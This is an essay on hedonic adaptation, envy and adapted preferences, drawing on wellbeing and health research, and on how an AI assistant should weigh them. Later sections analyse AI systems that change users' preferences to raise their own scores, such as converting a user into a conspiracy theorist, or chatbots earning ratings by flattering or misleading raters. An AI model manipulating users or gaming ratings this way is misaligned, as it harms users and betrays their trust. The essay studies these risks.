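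In a 2022 meta-analysis, Joel McGuire and colleagues combined 45 studies of cash transfers in low- and middle-income countries, covering 116,999 people. After two years on average, recipients' wellbeing and mental health were still about 0.1 standard deviations higher. The few studies that also measured effects on neighbours found no significant effect overall. So the large loss in the first Kenyan trial is probably not typical, although there are too few studies to rule out smaller losses.

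The gains faded faster in an American trial run by the non-profit OpenResearch. From late 2020, it gave 1,000 low-income adults in Illinois and Texas $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. Those getting $1,000 reported less stress and better mental health than the comparison group in the first year, but the differences had largely gone by the second.

Comparison is an unlikely reason for this. OpenResearch chose the recipients at random across two states, so few of their friends and neighbours would have received the money too. Adaptation fits better, but other explanations are possible. Prices rose quickly in 2021 and 2022, so $1,000 bought less each year, and recipients knew the payments would stop. Stress also differs from life satisfaction, which stayed higher for years among the Swedish lottery winners.

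A trial could separate comparison from adaptation by giving money to one household in some villages and to every household in others, then following them all for years. The difference in recipients' wellbeing between the two kinds of village in the first weeks would mostly measure comparison. The decline in their wellbeing over the years in villages where everyone gained would measure adaptation, if the researchers allowed for changes in villages that got nothing.

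### Should an AI count envy and pride?

Suppose an AI knows that a man would be happier if his neighbour's business failed. Russell, in *Provably Beneficial AI*, proposes to "zero out" such preferences. He calls them negative altruism, and he includes pride and envy as well as sadism. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he explains why he groups them together. Let *A* and *B* be the wellbeing of Alice and Bob, leaving aside how they feel about each other, and suppose that Alice cares about Bob, envies him when he is ahead and is proud when she is:

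Alice's utility = *A* + care × *B* − envy × (*B* − *A*) + pride × (*A* − *B*)

If care is 0.1 and envy and pride are 0.2 each, this simplifies to 1.4*A* − 0.3*B*. Even if Alice is quite fond of Bob, an AI that served only her could raise her utility by 3 by making him 10 worse off. In this formula, envy and pride have the same effect as a mild wish to hurt him. If envy and pride are both zero, her utility is *A* + 0.1*B*, and the AI has a small reason to help Bob.

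The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1977 for excluding antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. As a utilitarian, he wanted to count people's preferences, so he needed a reason to leave some out. His reason was that we count other people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another.

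This argument is persuasive about malice, but less so about a woman who is miserable because everyone she knows has overtaken her. A hedonist in particular has no obvious reason to ignore her misery, since it feels just as bad as misery from any other cause. Low status may also harm people's health. In the Whitehall studies of British civil servants, men in the lowest grades were much more likely to die of heart disease than men in the highest, although nearly all of them had secure jobs. Smoking and differences in background explain some of this gap, and poor health can hold back a career, so the studies don't prove that low rank itself kills. But people near the bottom also suffer losses that have nothing to do with envy, such as when a richer person outbids them for a flat.

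An AI could try to distinguish wanting others to have less from being harmed because they have more. One test is whether the person would be content if her loss were put right and the other person kept his gain. The underpaid lecturer would be content if the university raised her pay to match her colleague's, but the man who hopes his neighbour's business fails would not be content while it did well. The test doesn't work when people are hurt by being last, because someone always has to be last.

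A hedonic target counts the pain of envy, and a preference target counts the wish for others to have less, unless the designers exclude them. Russell and Harsanyi favor excluding the wish. An objective list ignores both, but it may still count a person's standing. Nussbaum's list, for example, includes being able to live without humiliation.

### One assistant for both neighbours, or one each

Suppose two neighbours each have an assistant that plans their weekends. It can book a holiday worth 3 to its user, which doesn't affect the neighbour. Or it can find extra work, which brings a gain of 10 but costs 5 in tiredness and lost time. With a weight of 0.6 on the other person, each one's gain from extra work also takes 6 from the neighbour. These are the results in the first period:

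| | He takes the holiday | He does extra work |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the holiday | 3 for her, 3 for him | −3 for her, 5 for him |
| She does extra work | 5 for her, −3 for him | −1 for her, −1 for him |

She is 2 better off with the extra work whatever he does, and the same is true for him. Two loyal assistants would therefore both choose the work, and both users would end up worse off than if they had gone on holiday. This gets worse over time, because they get used to the money and their remaining gain of 4 fades, but they are still working weekends.

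A single AI that served both neighbours and added up their happiness would book two holidays, for a total of 6. It wouldn't need to decide whether envy and pride count, because here one neighbour's pride always equals the other's envy, so they cancel in the total. Separate assistants could reach the same result by following Russell and setting pride and envy to zero. Each would then value the extra work at 4 − 5 = −1 and choose the holiday.

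The cancelling depends on the formula being linear. Card and colleagues found that people paid below the median lost satisfaction while those above it gained none, so comparison may do net harm. A shared AI that counted this harm would have a reason to narrow the gaps between its users, but also a reason to hide them. For instance, it might not tell the lecturer what her colleague earns, which would make her feel better but leave her underpaid.

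It would also be hard to keep everyone on the shared AI. A user who suspects that hers is holding her back for her neighbour's sake can switch to one that will help her get promoted, and once a few people do this, the rest have a reason to follow. Governments can use taxes, which don't depend on which assistant people use. Stevenson and Wolfers report that Layard argued for higher taxes on income or consumption because each person's extra work raises the standard by which others judge themselves. In the example, a tax of 3 on the extra work would be enough to make both assistants book the holiday.

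## Whose judgement counts, before or after adaptation?

Even if an AI serves only one person, she may judge the same condition differently at different times. A woman whose kidneys are failing may dread life on dialysis but later find it quite pleasant. Once she is on dialysis, her moods may be ordinary, yet she may still be willing to give up years of life to be healthy again. An AI deciding how much a cure is worth to her needs to know which of these judgements to use.

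Health services already face this choice. Many measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, which count a year in full health as 1 and a year of illness as less than 1. To find out how much less, researchers ask people what they would give up to avoid the illness. Kahneman (2008) points out in *QALYs versus Experience* that Britain and most other countries ask the general public rather than patients, and he thinks the answers mostly measure fear.

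### Dialysis, imagined and lived

People whose kidneys have failed typically spend about three hours on a dialysis machine three times a week and have to follow a strict diet. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) sampled the moods of 49 such patients and 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education for a week, on a scale from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). They also asked people to estimate their average mood in imagined circumstances.

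| | Mood during the week | Mood they imagined in a typical dialysis patient's life | Mood they imagined if they had never had kidney disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis patients | 0.70 | 0.63 | 1.16 |
| Healthy people | 0.83 | −0.38 | not asked |

The gap between the two groups' actual moods was small enough to be due to chance. Healthy people expected to feel bad on average if they lived as the patients did, but the patients mostly found that life pleasant. The patients also underestimated how far they had adapted. They thought their mood would average 1.16 if they had never been ill, well above the 0.83 that healthy people reported.

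Only 35 per cent of the patients invited agreed to take part, though those who declined reported similar moods on a short questionnaire. Scale shift may also hide a real difference between the groups, which Riis and colleagues doubt but cannot rule out. A weekly average also hides bad hours. In *Using Ecological Momentary Assessment to Redefine Postdialysis Fatigue*, a study of 156 patients, many reported worse mood and more fatigue after dialysis sessions.

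Outsiders don't always overestimate how bad a condition is. *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy* (Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues, 2005) found that people in pain valued life with pain less than other people did. The researchers had expected this because pain has no clear outward sign. An assistant that relied on outsiders' judgements might therefore put too much value on restoring the woman's hand and too little on relieving her pain.

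### Trading years of life for a cure

Many patients who feel almost as good as healthy people say that they would still make large sacrifices for a cure. Peter Ubel and his colleagues studied patients with a colostomy, an opening in the belly through which waste leaves the body and collects in a bag. They asked the patients to imagine that they had ten years left, and to say how much of that time they would give up to spend the rest without a colostomy. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) reports that the median answer was 18 months, or 15 per cent, though the patients' moods were similar to other people's. In an older study, many dialysis patients said that they would give up more than half of their remaining years for working kidneys.

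*Misremembering colostomies?* (Smith, Sherriff and colleagues, 2006) surveyed 95 current colostomy patients, 100 former patients who had regained normal bowel function, and 567 members of the public. The former patients valued life with a colostomy much lower than the current patients did, and about as low as the public did. Kahneman, describing the same study, says the former patients estimated the loss at twice what the current patients did, which would be about three years out of ten. Yet the three groups' moods at the time of the survey hardly differed.

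John Stuart Mill thought that people who have known two pleasures should decide which is better. The former patients have lived both with and without a colostomy, as that standard requires. But Smith and colleagues suspect that they relied on a theory of what a colostomy must do to a person's life rather than on memories of how they had felt. Kahneman notes that current patients recalled being much happier before the operation than they probably were.

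### When hope slows adaptation

Surgeons can reverse some colostomies, but others are permanent. *Happily Hopeless*, by Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, followed 71 people with colostomies or similar openings, starting a week after they left hospital. On a scale from 0 to 10, life ratings rose from 5.6 to 6.9 over six months among the 30 people whose openings were permanent, and fell from 5.8 to 5.3 among the 41 who could hope for a reversal. Hoping for a reversal may have kept reminding them of what they lacked, or they may have put off the painful work of coming to terms with a condition that might not last.

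The study is small, with only 33 people giving usable scores at both the start and the end. Patients were also not randomly assigned to the permanent or reversible group. More of the permanent patients had had cancer, for example, although the analysis adjusts for that. Thirteen people in the reversible group had their reversal by six months, so their last scores didn't count. Those still waiting may have had delays or complications, which could explain some of their disappointment.

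If hope does slow adaptation, telling the woman that surgeons might repair her hand could make her less happy. Suppose that the news lowers her happiness by 0.5 points in each of the 12 periods she has to wait, and that the operation has a one in five chance of giving her the total gain of 20 points from the background model. She would lose 6 points while waiting and gain only 4 on average from the operation, so an assistant with a hedonic target would not tell her, even though most people would want to be told.

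### How well people foresee their own recovery

Asking people how they would feel after a particular event focuses their attention on it, which may itself cause them to mispredict. Odermatt and Stutzer (2015), in *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, avoided this problem by using the German panel, which between 1991 and 2004 asked people how satisfied they were and how satisfied they expected to be in five years. They compared the forecasts people made at their first interview after an event with the satisfaction those people reported five years later.

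Newly widowed people were 1.23 points below their usual satisfaction. They expected to be 0.61 below it in five years, but by then they were back to their usual level. Newlyweds were 0.34 above their usual level and expected to be 0.20 above it, but ended up only 0.07 above. People who had just become unemployed or disabled were too pessimistic by about 0.2 points. Odermatt and Stutzer (2017) later added separation and divorce, and found no consistent error in either direction.

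Their 2017 version describes such errors with a simple formula:

forecast = (1 − *α*) × future satisfaction + *α* × present satisfaction

If *α* is 0, people forecast perfectly, and if it is 1, they expect to stay as satisfied as they are now. The 2015 estimates give an *α* of about 0.5 for both widowhood and marriage, so people foresaw roughly half of their return to normal after either event.

A widow might also be too pessimistic because she doesn't expect to find a new partner. But people who stayed widowed or disabled made errors of a similar size, so unforeseen adaptation probably explains at least part of the pessimism. The method assumes that an event doesn't change how people use the scale, which is doubtful given the evidence on scale shift.

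An assistant can't correct for all this by telling everyone that they will adapt better than they think. In *After Adversity Strikes*, Peeters, Smith and colleagues (2012) studied people with new disabilities, including 55 new colostomy patients questioned three times. These people expected their wellbeing to improve significantly, but it improved little. Whether people overestimate or underestimate how well they will adapt may depend on the condition and on how long researchers wait before checking.

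### Why outsiders get it wrong

One explanation, described by Sprangers and Schwartz, is that a healthy person imagining a disability focuses on what it would change, while a disabled person considers her whole life, most of which may have little to do with the disability. Psychologists call the healthy person's mistake the focusing illusion. It may matter less for illness than for other changes, since Riis and colleagues cite two studies of health judgements that make it a less plausible explanation there.

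People also forget that they will adapt. Ubel and colleagues asked volunteers to recall good and bad events in their lives and consider whether their feelings had faded more than they expected. Afterwards, the volunteers gave higher estimates of the quality of life with paraplegia or an amputated leg. A related error is projection bias, which the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) defines as exaggerating how much our future tastes will resemble our present ones. A keen runner who imagines using a wheelchair may assume they would still want to run every morning.

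If the wish to avoid disability came only from such errors, correcting them should weaken it. Ubel and his colleagues tested this by giving people the same exercise before asking how many years of life, or how large a risk of death, they would accept to be free of paraplegia, a colostomy, an amputation or chronic pain. The exercise made no significant difference to their answers. Loewenstein and Ubel take this as evidence that people want to be healthy for reasons other than mood, but one short exercise may also be too weak to change such a strong fear.

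### Why neither utility is enough

Dolan and Kahneman (2008), in *Interpretations of utility and their implications for the valuation of health*, argue that decision utility is unlikely to be a good guide to how experiences feel, and that economists should try to measure experienced utility instead. This argument is strong where choices depend on forecasts as poor as those about dialysis. In his lecture, Kahneman gives another example: energy matters a great deal to how patients rate their own wellbeing, but the public gives it much less weight, so a health service that follows the public may neglect tiredness. Still, according to the Office of Health Economics' summary of the lecture, he sees grounds for measuring both decision utility and experienced utility, among patients as well as the public.

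Loewenstein and Ubel agree that people often choose badly, but think it would be a mistake to rely only on how people feel. If people with paraplegia are nearly as happy as everyone else, a government that cared only about mood would have little reason to prevent spinal injuries. This example may overstate how well people adapt, since the panel data on severe disability show a large and lasting fall in satisfaction. Loewenstein and Ubel argue that people also care about having opportunities, about meaning, and about a bereavement even when it now causes only occasional grief.

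Loewenstein and Ubel also describe a study of how people value a good death. Respondents read about patients who spent their last month in intensive care, and said how much healthy life they would give up for less pain, more control and better support for their families in that month. The median answer was about eight months. Loewenstein and Ubel doubt that adding up how good or bad each moment feels can explain this. A hedonist could reply that one terrible month can outweigh eight good ones, but it is at least as likely that people care how their lives end.

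They propose that people choose after learning as much as possible about how each condition feels to those who have it. For public spending, they suggest that a random group of citizens hear the evidence and discuss it at length. They admit that this is hard to do well. Nobody has found out how to make a healthy person appreciate what life with a colostomy is like after years of getting used to it.

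People can go wrong even when they have all the facts. Ubel and colleagues described two operations for colon cancer and asked people to choose one. Both cure 80 per cent of patients without complications. In the first, the remaining 20 per cent die, while in the second, 16 per cent die and 4 per cent survive with a complication such as a colostomy. More than 90 per cent of people said they would rather have any of the complications than die, yet most chose the first operation, which has the higher death rate.

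### Sour grapes

The philosopher Jon Elster proposed asking how a preference came about. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), he argues that the fox's preference is suspect because the fox unknowingly stopped wanting the grapes to escape the frustration of not getting them. This differs from deliberately training yourself to want less, as the Stoics advised, or trying two ways of life and learning which suits you. One sign of sour grapes is that the old desire returns as soon as the grapes are within reach. We would have much less reason for suspicion if the fox could easily reach them and still didn't want them.

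By Elster's test, the colostomy patients look like the fox. People living with a colostomy judge it fairly mildly, while former patients judge it about twice as harshly. But the former patients' harsher judgement seems to come from remembering more misery than they felt. The pattern shows that people's judgements change with their situation, but not which judgement is right. It also comes from comparing different people, while Elster's test concerns changes in one person's wants.

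A preference with a suspect origin can also turn out well. A violinist who loses a finger may take up composing only because she can't bear to think about the violin. Ten years later she may love composing more than she ever loved playing. An assistant that discounted this love because it began as consolation would be acting on preferences she no longer has.

### Taking disabled people at their word

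The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects to dismissing what disabled people say about their lives as adaptive preference. In a 2009 article and in *The Minority Body* (2016), she argues that this dismissal assumes what it is supposed to prove. We call the fox's preference sour grapes because we already think the grapes are good and he is missing out. To say the same of a deaf woman who is glad to be deaf, we must already think deafness is bad for her. By the same reasoning, people in a hostile town could dismiss a gay man's happiness as something he had talked himself into.

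Barnes thinks being physically disabled doesn't by itself make a person worse off. It may rule out particular goods, such as hearing music, but much of the harm comes from prejudice and from buildings that disabled people can't get into. The philosophers Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu replied in 2016 that this view makes it hard to explain why it is wrong to cause a disability. Barnes can answer that it is wrong to change someone's body without consent, and that learning to live in a new way is hard even if the new life is just as good. The second point would count a little against the woman's hand operation, since she would have to relearn how to do things with two hands.

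Barnes is right that satisfaction with a disabled life is no evidence of self-deception. But an assistant that takes people at their word must also take it seriously when patients who call themselves happy badly want a cure, as some may. That wish may come partly from a mistake, since the dialysis patients overestimated how good they would feel if they were healthy, and partly from other people's prejudice. Patients also differ. *Psychosocial effects and quality of life after stoma surgery*, a review of interviews with people who have had a colostomy or similar operation, reports that some felt they had been given a second chance. In *Self-management experience in adults with colostomies due to colorectal cancer*, patients described a colostomy as endurable but not something they got used to.

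### Misfortunes that people get over

In *Love and Death* (2007), the philosopher Dan Moller considers evidence that most people recover from the death of a husband or wife sooner than they expect. This is comforting, but he also finds it troubling. A widow who feels fine a year later no longer feels how much she has lost, although her loss is as great as it was on the day of the funeral. On this view, her early grief was the more accurate judgement, and she sees her situation less clearly because she has adapted.

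This helps explain why people dread misfortunes they will get over. A woman who fears her husband's death cares about more than her own mood, as does the mother who would never undo her son's recovery. An assistant that judged the husband's death only by how widows feel years later would put too little effort into keeping him alive.

But early grief is an imperfect measure of loss, because it also includes shock, sleepless nights and the strangeness of an empty house, which have little to do with how much her husband was worth to her. She can also know what she has lost without hurting every day. A puzzle remains, which Berislav Marušić discusses in *Do Reasons Expire?* (2018). Her husband's death was a good reason to grieve, and it is still a fact, yet it seems all right for her to stop grieving.

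### Three rules for one operation

Suppose that repairing the woman's hand would require a year of painful rehabilitation. She has got used to the injury, and says a working hand would be worth at most eight months of rehabilitation. If the pattern for colostomies also holds for hands, people who have already had the repair would say it was worth about twice that, or 16 months.

An assistant could rely on people with experience, but they disagree. Those who live with an injured hand would advise her against the operation, and those who have had theirs repaired would advise her to have it. *Measuring Health-State Utility via Cured Patients*, a book chapter on disability and health policy, considers relying on people like the second group. They know both conditions, but if they misremember the injury as the former colostomy patients seem to have misremembered theirs, they will exaggerate what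 she has to gain. An assistant that went by recorded moods instead would probably favour leaving the hand alone, because a year of pain would outweigh a small change in how she feels. But by the same measure, a surgeon would have had little reason to save her hand in the first place.

Alternatively, the assistant could inform her fully, telling her how people feel with and without the repair, and follow her choice. However, Loewenstein and Ubel report that patients choose differently depending on whether they hear about the risks or the benefits first. She might accept 10 months of rehabilitation if she hears the risks first and 14 if she hears the benefits first. If so, the assistant makes the decision for her by choosing the order. It also matters when she chooses. Given the same facts a week after the injury, she might have agreed at once. Informing her doesn't solve this problem of changing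 preferences, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise. Still, the rule has the advantage of leaving the choice to the person who will live with the result.

A more cautious assistant would act only if the evidence about experience and her informed choice both favoured the operation. It wouldn't push her into surgery for her own good, or spend a fortune on something she wants but would hardly notice. But it would also do nothing whenever the two disagree. If she decided after careful thought that she wanted to play the piano again, the assistant would refuse to help because her mood probably wouldn't improve enough. The rule therefore favours whatever condition she is already in, much as the man's choice about Fridays depended on his current schedule.

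It would be better to require both only when the assistant acts without being asked, and to let her informed choice decide when she asks for something herself. She could then have her operation. Sen's contented man would still get nothing, because he doesn't ask, and adaptation has shaped how he feels and what he would choose.

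## Should an AI alter expectations, tastes or the baseline itself?

Sen's contented man expects very little, so an assistant might help him more by raising his expectations than by granting his few requests. A higher baseline would also outlast many improvements in a person's circumstances. Whether an AI should change people rather than their circumstances depends partly on what adaptation does for them.

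### Why minds adapt

In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, Rayo and Becker (2005) treat happiness as a measuring instrument that evolution shaped to help people choose. Happiness has upper and lower limits because the brain is finite, and people can't rank two options if the difference in expected happiness is too small.

Suppose a gatherer's happiness runs from 0 to 1, and she notices only differences larger than 0.05. One valley would yield 10 kilos of fruit and another 12. If her happiness rises evenly as the harvest goes from 0 to 100 kilos, the two valleys differ by only 0.02 in how happy they make her, and she can't tell which is better. If the whole rise happens between 5 and 15 kilos, the difference is 0.2 and she picks the right one. But in a richer season the valleys might yield 60 and 62 kilos. Both would make her as happy as she can be, and she would be guessing again. To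 choose well in both seasons, she needs the range over which her happiness rises to move with the harvest she can expect.

In the model, the best curve is a single step. She is as happy as possible if her harvest beats the reference point and as unhappy as possible if it doesn't. The reference point is the best forecast of what she could achieve, and it draws on her neighbours' harvests as well as her own. In one version:

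reference point = her last harvest + neighbours' harvest now − neighbours' last harvest

If she always harvests 10 while her neighbours go from 10 to 14 and stay there, her reference point jumps to 14 for one period and then returns to 10, so she is hurt only in the period when she falls behind. In the earlier model of comparison, the hurt never faded. This version fits the first Kenyan cash trial better, because the loss to neighbours there shrank with time.

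The model also implies that average happiness is the same in every period, however rich people become. The evidence on unemployment and severe disability contradicts that, so the model can be only part of the explanation. It also describes what helped hunter-gatherers to reproduce, which may not be what makes a life go well.

If a gatherer's reference point simply followed her past harvests, and she knew it, she could work less one week to make the next easier to enjoy. Rayo and Becker suggest that people may not do this because they don't foresee how they will adapt. The poor forecasts that newlyweds and widows make may therefore have been useful in discouraging this strategy.

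Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested a related idea in simulations. Their agents learn by trial and error which actions pay off, and the reward they learn from has three parts:

reward = *w*₁ × payoff + *w*₂ × (payoff − expected payoff) + *w*₃ × (payoff − aspiration)

Suppose an agent has found a spot with a payoff of 1. If only the payoff counts, its reward is 1 and it has little reason to leave. If its aspiration is 4, and *w*₁ and *w*₃ are both 0.5, its reward is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. An agent that expects a reward of 0 from untried places will now explore them.

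Agents with the extra terms learned faster and collected more in a wide range of settings, especially where payoffs were rare or kept moving. They were also less happy, but this partly follows from the definition, because Dubey and colleagues define happiness as the reward itself, and the extra terms subtract from it. The agents did worse when the aspiration was too high, and when there were many similar options, they stayed dissatisfied without doing any better. Discontent seems to help only while there is something better to find, and a person whose assistant does the searching may need less of it.

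Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, asks how an agent could choose its own goals, and proposes that it should pursue whatever will turn out better than it expects:

pull of a goal = its value − (1 − *α*) × the value the agent already expects

With *α* = 0, a goal loses its pull once the agent fully expects it. With *α* = 0.3, a fully expected goal worth 10 keeps a pull of 3. An agent with *α* = 0 can't gain by rating everything highly, because its expectations would rise to match and nothing would attract it. Gershman cites two studies as evidence that people work in a similar way. The 1978 lottery study is weak support. Better support comes from an experiment in which people's wellbeing while gambling closely followed how recent results compared with their expectations.

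These accounts explain why adaptation may have been useful, but they don't show that it is good for the person who adapts. Even so, removing adaptation would probably lead people to make worse choices unless something else served the same function.

### Lifting the whole range

In BLTC's *Superhappiness*, an essay for the organisation he founded, the philosopher David Pearce proposes using genetic and other biological changes to raise the baseline around which people's feelings vary. He would keep the ups and downs because they carry useful information. He contrasts this with wireheading, which means stimulating the brain's reward centres directly, whatever the person is doing.

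Suppose a quarrel feels like a 3 to someone, an ordinary day like a 5 and dinner with friends like a 7. Pearce's proposal might raise these to 6, 8 and 10. Dinner would still feel 4 points better than a quarrel, so she would have as much reason as before to choose it. A wirehead would feel 10 during all three and have no reason to prefer any of them.

Pearce argues that longer lives and greater intelligence won't make people much happier in the long run unless their baseline happiness rises too. He gives priority to relieving suffering, but sees no good reason to stop once it is gone. He also doesn't think a higher baseline would cut people off from reality as an experience machine would, since happy people tend to have full social lives and depressed people tend to withdraw. This pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because having friends also makes people happy.

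Rayo and Becker's model limits how good people can feel. If that limit is 10, a lift of 3 makes everything that used to score 7 or more feel the same. Pearce therefore has to raise the limit too, which he expects future biology to do. People also act on how bad they feel, not only on comparisons between options. A woman who sees a doctor only when she feels worse than a 4 might never go for the same illness after a lift of 3. Pearce himself warns about mania, in which people feel marvellous and lose their critical judgement.

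The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky would normally try changing the environment before changing minds. He suspects that good events feel good partly by comparison with worse ones, and that removing adaptation may come close to removing boredom. So he asks how far improved circumstances alone could satisfy someone who needs each year's greatest pleasure to be 10 per cent better than the last.

In a half-joking calculation, he assumes that an intense pleasure releases a microgram of chemicals in the brain, and that ten times the pleasure would need ten times as much. The amount could then grow by a factor of about 10⁴⁷ before it collapsed into a black hole. At 10 per cent a year, pleasure grows tenfold about every 24 years, and 47 tenfold increases take about 1,136 years, so his figure of under 1,200 years is right.

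The result depends on Yudkowsky's demand for percentage growth. In the background model, fixed-size improvements are enough to keep a person above her baseline, and they would use up the same factor far more slowly. He uses percentages because people tend to notice changes in proportion to what is already there. Even with percentage growth, someone who lives for 80 years needs a factor of only about 2,000 at 10 per cent a year, or about 5 at 2 per cent, so there may be plenty of room to improve circumstances over an ordinary lifespan.

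He makes one exception. If people have a largely genetic set point that no improvement shifts for long, he would remove that set point without hesitation. The panel and lottery studies weaken that premise, since some changes in circumstances affect people for many years.

### Can getting used to things be the right response?

Pearce and Yudkowsky discuss adaptation as something people might re-engineer. *Take In Your Hen*, a paper forthcoming in Philosophers' Imprint, defends adaptation as fitting. An emotion is fitting when its object merits it, as danger merits fear, whether or not the emotion is useful.

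The title comes from a children's story about an old woman who finds her house too small. A wise man tells her to take in her hen, then her goat, pig and cow, and finally to turn them all out again. Now the house seems enormous. Since it is the same house, she seems to have misjudged it either before or after. The paper argues that she need not have done:

1. It is fitting to be happy to the extent that your circumstances are good.
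2. Human happiness has an upper limit. Goodness has none, since even a perfect life could be longer.
3. Fitting happiness therefore can't be a simple proportion of the best possible. Every actual life falls infinitely short of that, so nobody should ever be happy at all, which is absurd.
4. Nor can there be one fixed level of goodness that merits full happiness. Suppose a person's life realistically varies between 5 and 10 units. If the level is 1,000, she should never be more than 1 per cent happy. If it is 2, she should always be completely happy. Either way, what happens to her hardly matters.
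5. The level should therefore move with a person's circumstances. Clean water might merit 80 per cent happiness when it first arrives and 55 per cent once it is normal.

The level should also move fairly quickly, because someone who is still overjoyed about her wedding has little room left to respond to the birth of her child. But it shouldn't move instantly, since a flash of joy hardly counts as a response. The paper applies the same reasoning to misfortunes, so a person with arthritis should be sad about it, but only for a time.

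Step 4 doesn't follow, because a fixed curve can flatten gradually. Suppose fitting happiness, as a percentage, is 100 × goodness ÷ (goodness + 7). A medieval labourer with 2 units should then be 22 per cent happy, someone whose life varies between 5 and 10 should vary between 42 and 59 per cent, and someone in a paradise of 100 should be at 93 per cent. On this curve, everyone has some reason to be happy, and fitting happiness varies substantially with the changes most people see. It becomes insensitive to changes only far above that range. So the mismatch between the two scales is some reason to adapt, but it doesn't make adapting necessary.

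The case for adapting quickly also seems to rest on the wrong kind of reason. The paper itself points out that a joke doesn't become funnier just because laughing would please your boss. Similarly, keeping room for future joy is a benefit of getting used to a marriage, but it has no obvious bearing on how much joy the marriage merits now.

The paper leaves open whether the baseline is what a person already has, what was recently probable, or what could easily have happened instead. Under either of the first two, Sen's poor man is right not to be unhappy, because he has always been poor and had no reason to expect anything else. But if the baseline is what could easily have happened, he has good reason to be unhappy if his employer could easily have paid him a fair wage.

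Even if adaptation is fitting, an AI needs further justification for causing it. The wise man didn't improve the house, and in the background model the old woman's misery while the animals were indoors cancels out her later delight.

### Treatment, acceptance and manipulation

People change each other's moods, tastes and expectations all the time. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) gives the examples of moral education and addiction treatment, in which institutions set out to change what people want. An AI that never did this would teach poorly and be useless as a therapist. Whether it should make a particular change depends on whether the person agrees to it, whether she can undo it, and who gains from it.

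| Change | Does she agree? | Can she undo it? | Who gains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating her depression | Usually, though severe depression can make it hard to decide | Often, by stopping treatment with care | Mainly her |
| Teaching her to accept chronic pain | She has to practise it, so it hardly works otherwise | She can stop practising | Her, unless it replaces treatment |
| Lowering her expectations | An AI could do it without her noticing | Her expectations may recover, but chances she let go may not return | Often someone else |
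| Changing what she values | Her answers before and after may differ | She may no longer want to | Depends on who chose the new values |

Treating depression often does more than raise the baseline. Depressed people may stop enjoying things they used to love, so successful treatment can restore their own reactions instead of replacing them, and can bring back the differences between good and bad days that Pearce wants to keep.

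Acceptance and low expectations can look the same on a survey. A woman who has learned to accept her pain may spend less of the day fighting it, but still think it is bad and book an operation when one becomes available. If an assistant has instead persuaded her that nobody her age can expect to be free of pain, she won't book the operation.

The same training can also be acceptable from one source and suspect from another. If the woman with the injured hand asks for a course on wanting less because she is tired of envying her sister, that is her choice. But if her employer provides the assistant, and it suggests the course in the week she was going to ask for a pay rise, she has good reason to be insulted.

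### Reward functions that an AI can change

Consent is hardest to use as a test when an AI can change a person until she approves of the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, state this problem mathematically. AI training usually assumes one fixed reward function, which scores whatever happens. In their version the scores also depend on the person's state of mind, *θ*, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can change *θ*. The reference point in the background model would be part of it. The AI maximises

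total score = sum over all steps of *R*<sub>*θ*</sub>(what happens at that step)

and someone has to decide which *θ* does the scoring.

In their example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob scores the first showing at −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each further showing at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, the eight rules that Carroll and colleagues compare give these results for three showings:

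| Whose scores count | Score for three showings | What the AI does | Where the rule can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Converts him | It rewards any change in him that pays off later |
| Bob as he is at the end | 300 | Converts him | It ignores what he wanted before |
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | Leaves him alone | If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one |
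| Bob as he would have become without the AI | −300 | Leaves him alone | It gives up on helping him develop beyond that |
| Bob at each step, with any influence on his *θ* banned | Not allowed | Leaves him alone | It also bans teaching and therapy |
| Bob at each step, looking only one step ahead | −100 for the first | Leaves him alone | It can favour clickbait, which pleases now and disappoints later |
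| A version of Bob that the designers choose | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | Someone has to choose it |
| Every possible Bob, none of whom may do worse than if the AI did nothing | −300 for one Bob, 300 for another | Leaves him alone | It may never allow the AI to do anything |

Carroll and colleagues compare the first rule to recommendation systems that maximise clicks over time. They compare the second to ordinary chatbot training, where an answer can get a high rating by flattering or misleading the rater.

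Planning further ahead can give an AI more reason to change people. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases with one possible, irreversible change, an AI using the first rule will make the change if it plans far enough ahead and the changed person's average scores would be higher. Suppose training someone to expect less upsets her by 100 points at first and then makes each day 0.1 points better. The AI will train her if it plans three years ahead, but not if it plans only one.

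The same scores can also fit a case where the AI's influence is good. Suppose that, instead of conspiracy theories, the AI offers Bob sessions to overcome a fear of flying. He hates the first session and is glad of the rest. Most people would now want the AI to go ahead, although every score is the same. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure alone may not identify the right rule. The scores don't include whether Bob asked for the sessions or whether someone profits from his new beliefs.

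### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran would allow influence but limit its size. They compare a person's preferences under the AI's plan with a baseline path, meaning how her preferences would have developed otherwise. The gap at time *t* is

Δ(*t*) = distance between her expected preferences under the AI's plan and on the baseline path

and a plan must satisfy both of these limits:

Δ(*t*) ≤ *δ*<sub>max</sub> at every *t*

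sum of all the Δ(*t*) ≤ *B*

Suppose a man rates the importance of his career at 6 out of 10 and would keep doing so without the AI. The largest gap allowed is 1, and the budget *B* for five months is 4.

| His rating in month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual fall | 5.75 | 5.5 | 5.25 | 5 | 5 | 3.5, allowed |
| Sudden fall | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5, over budget |
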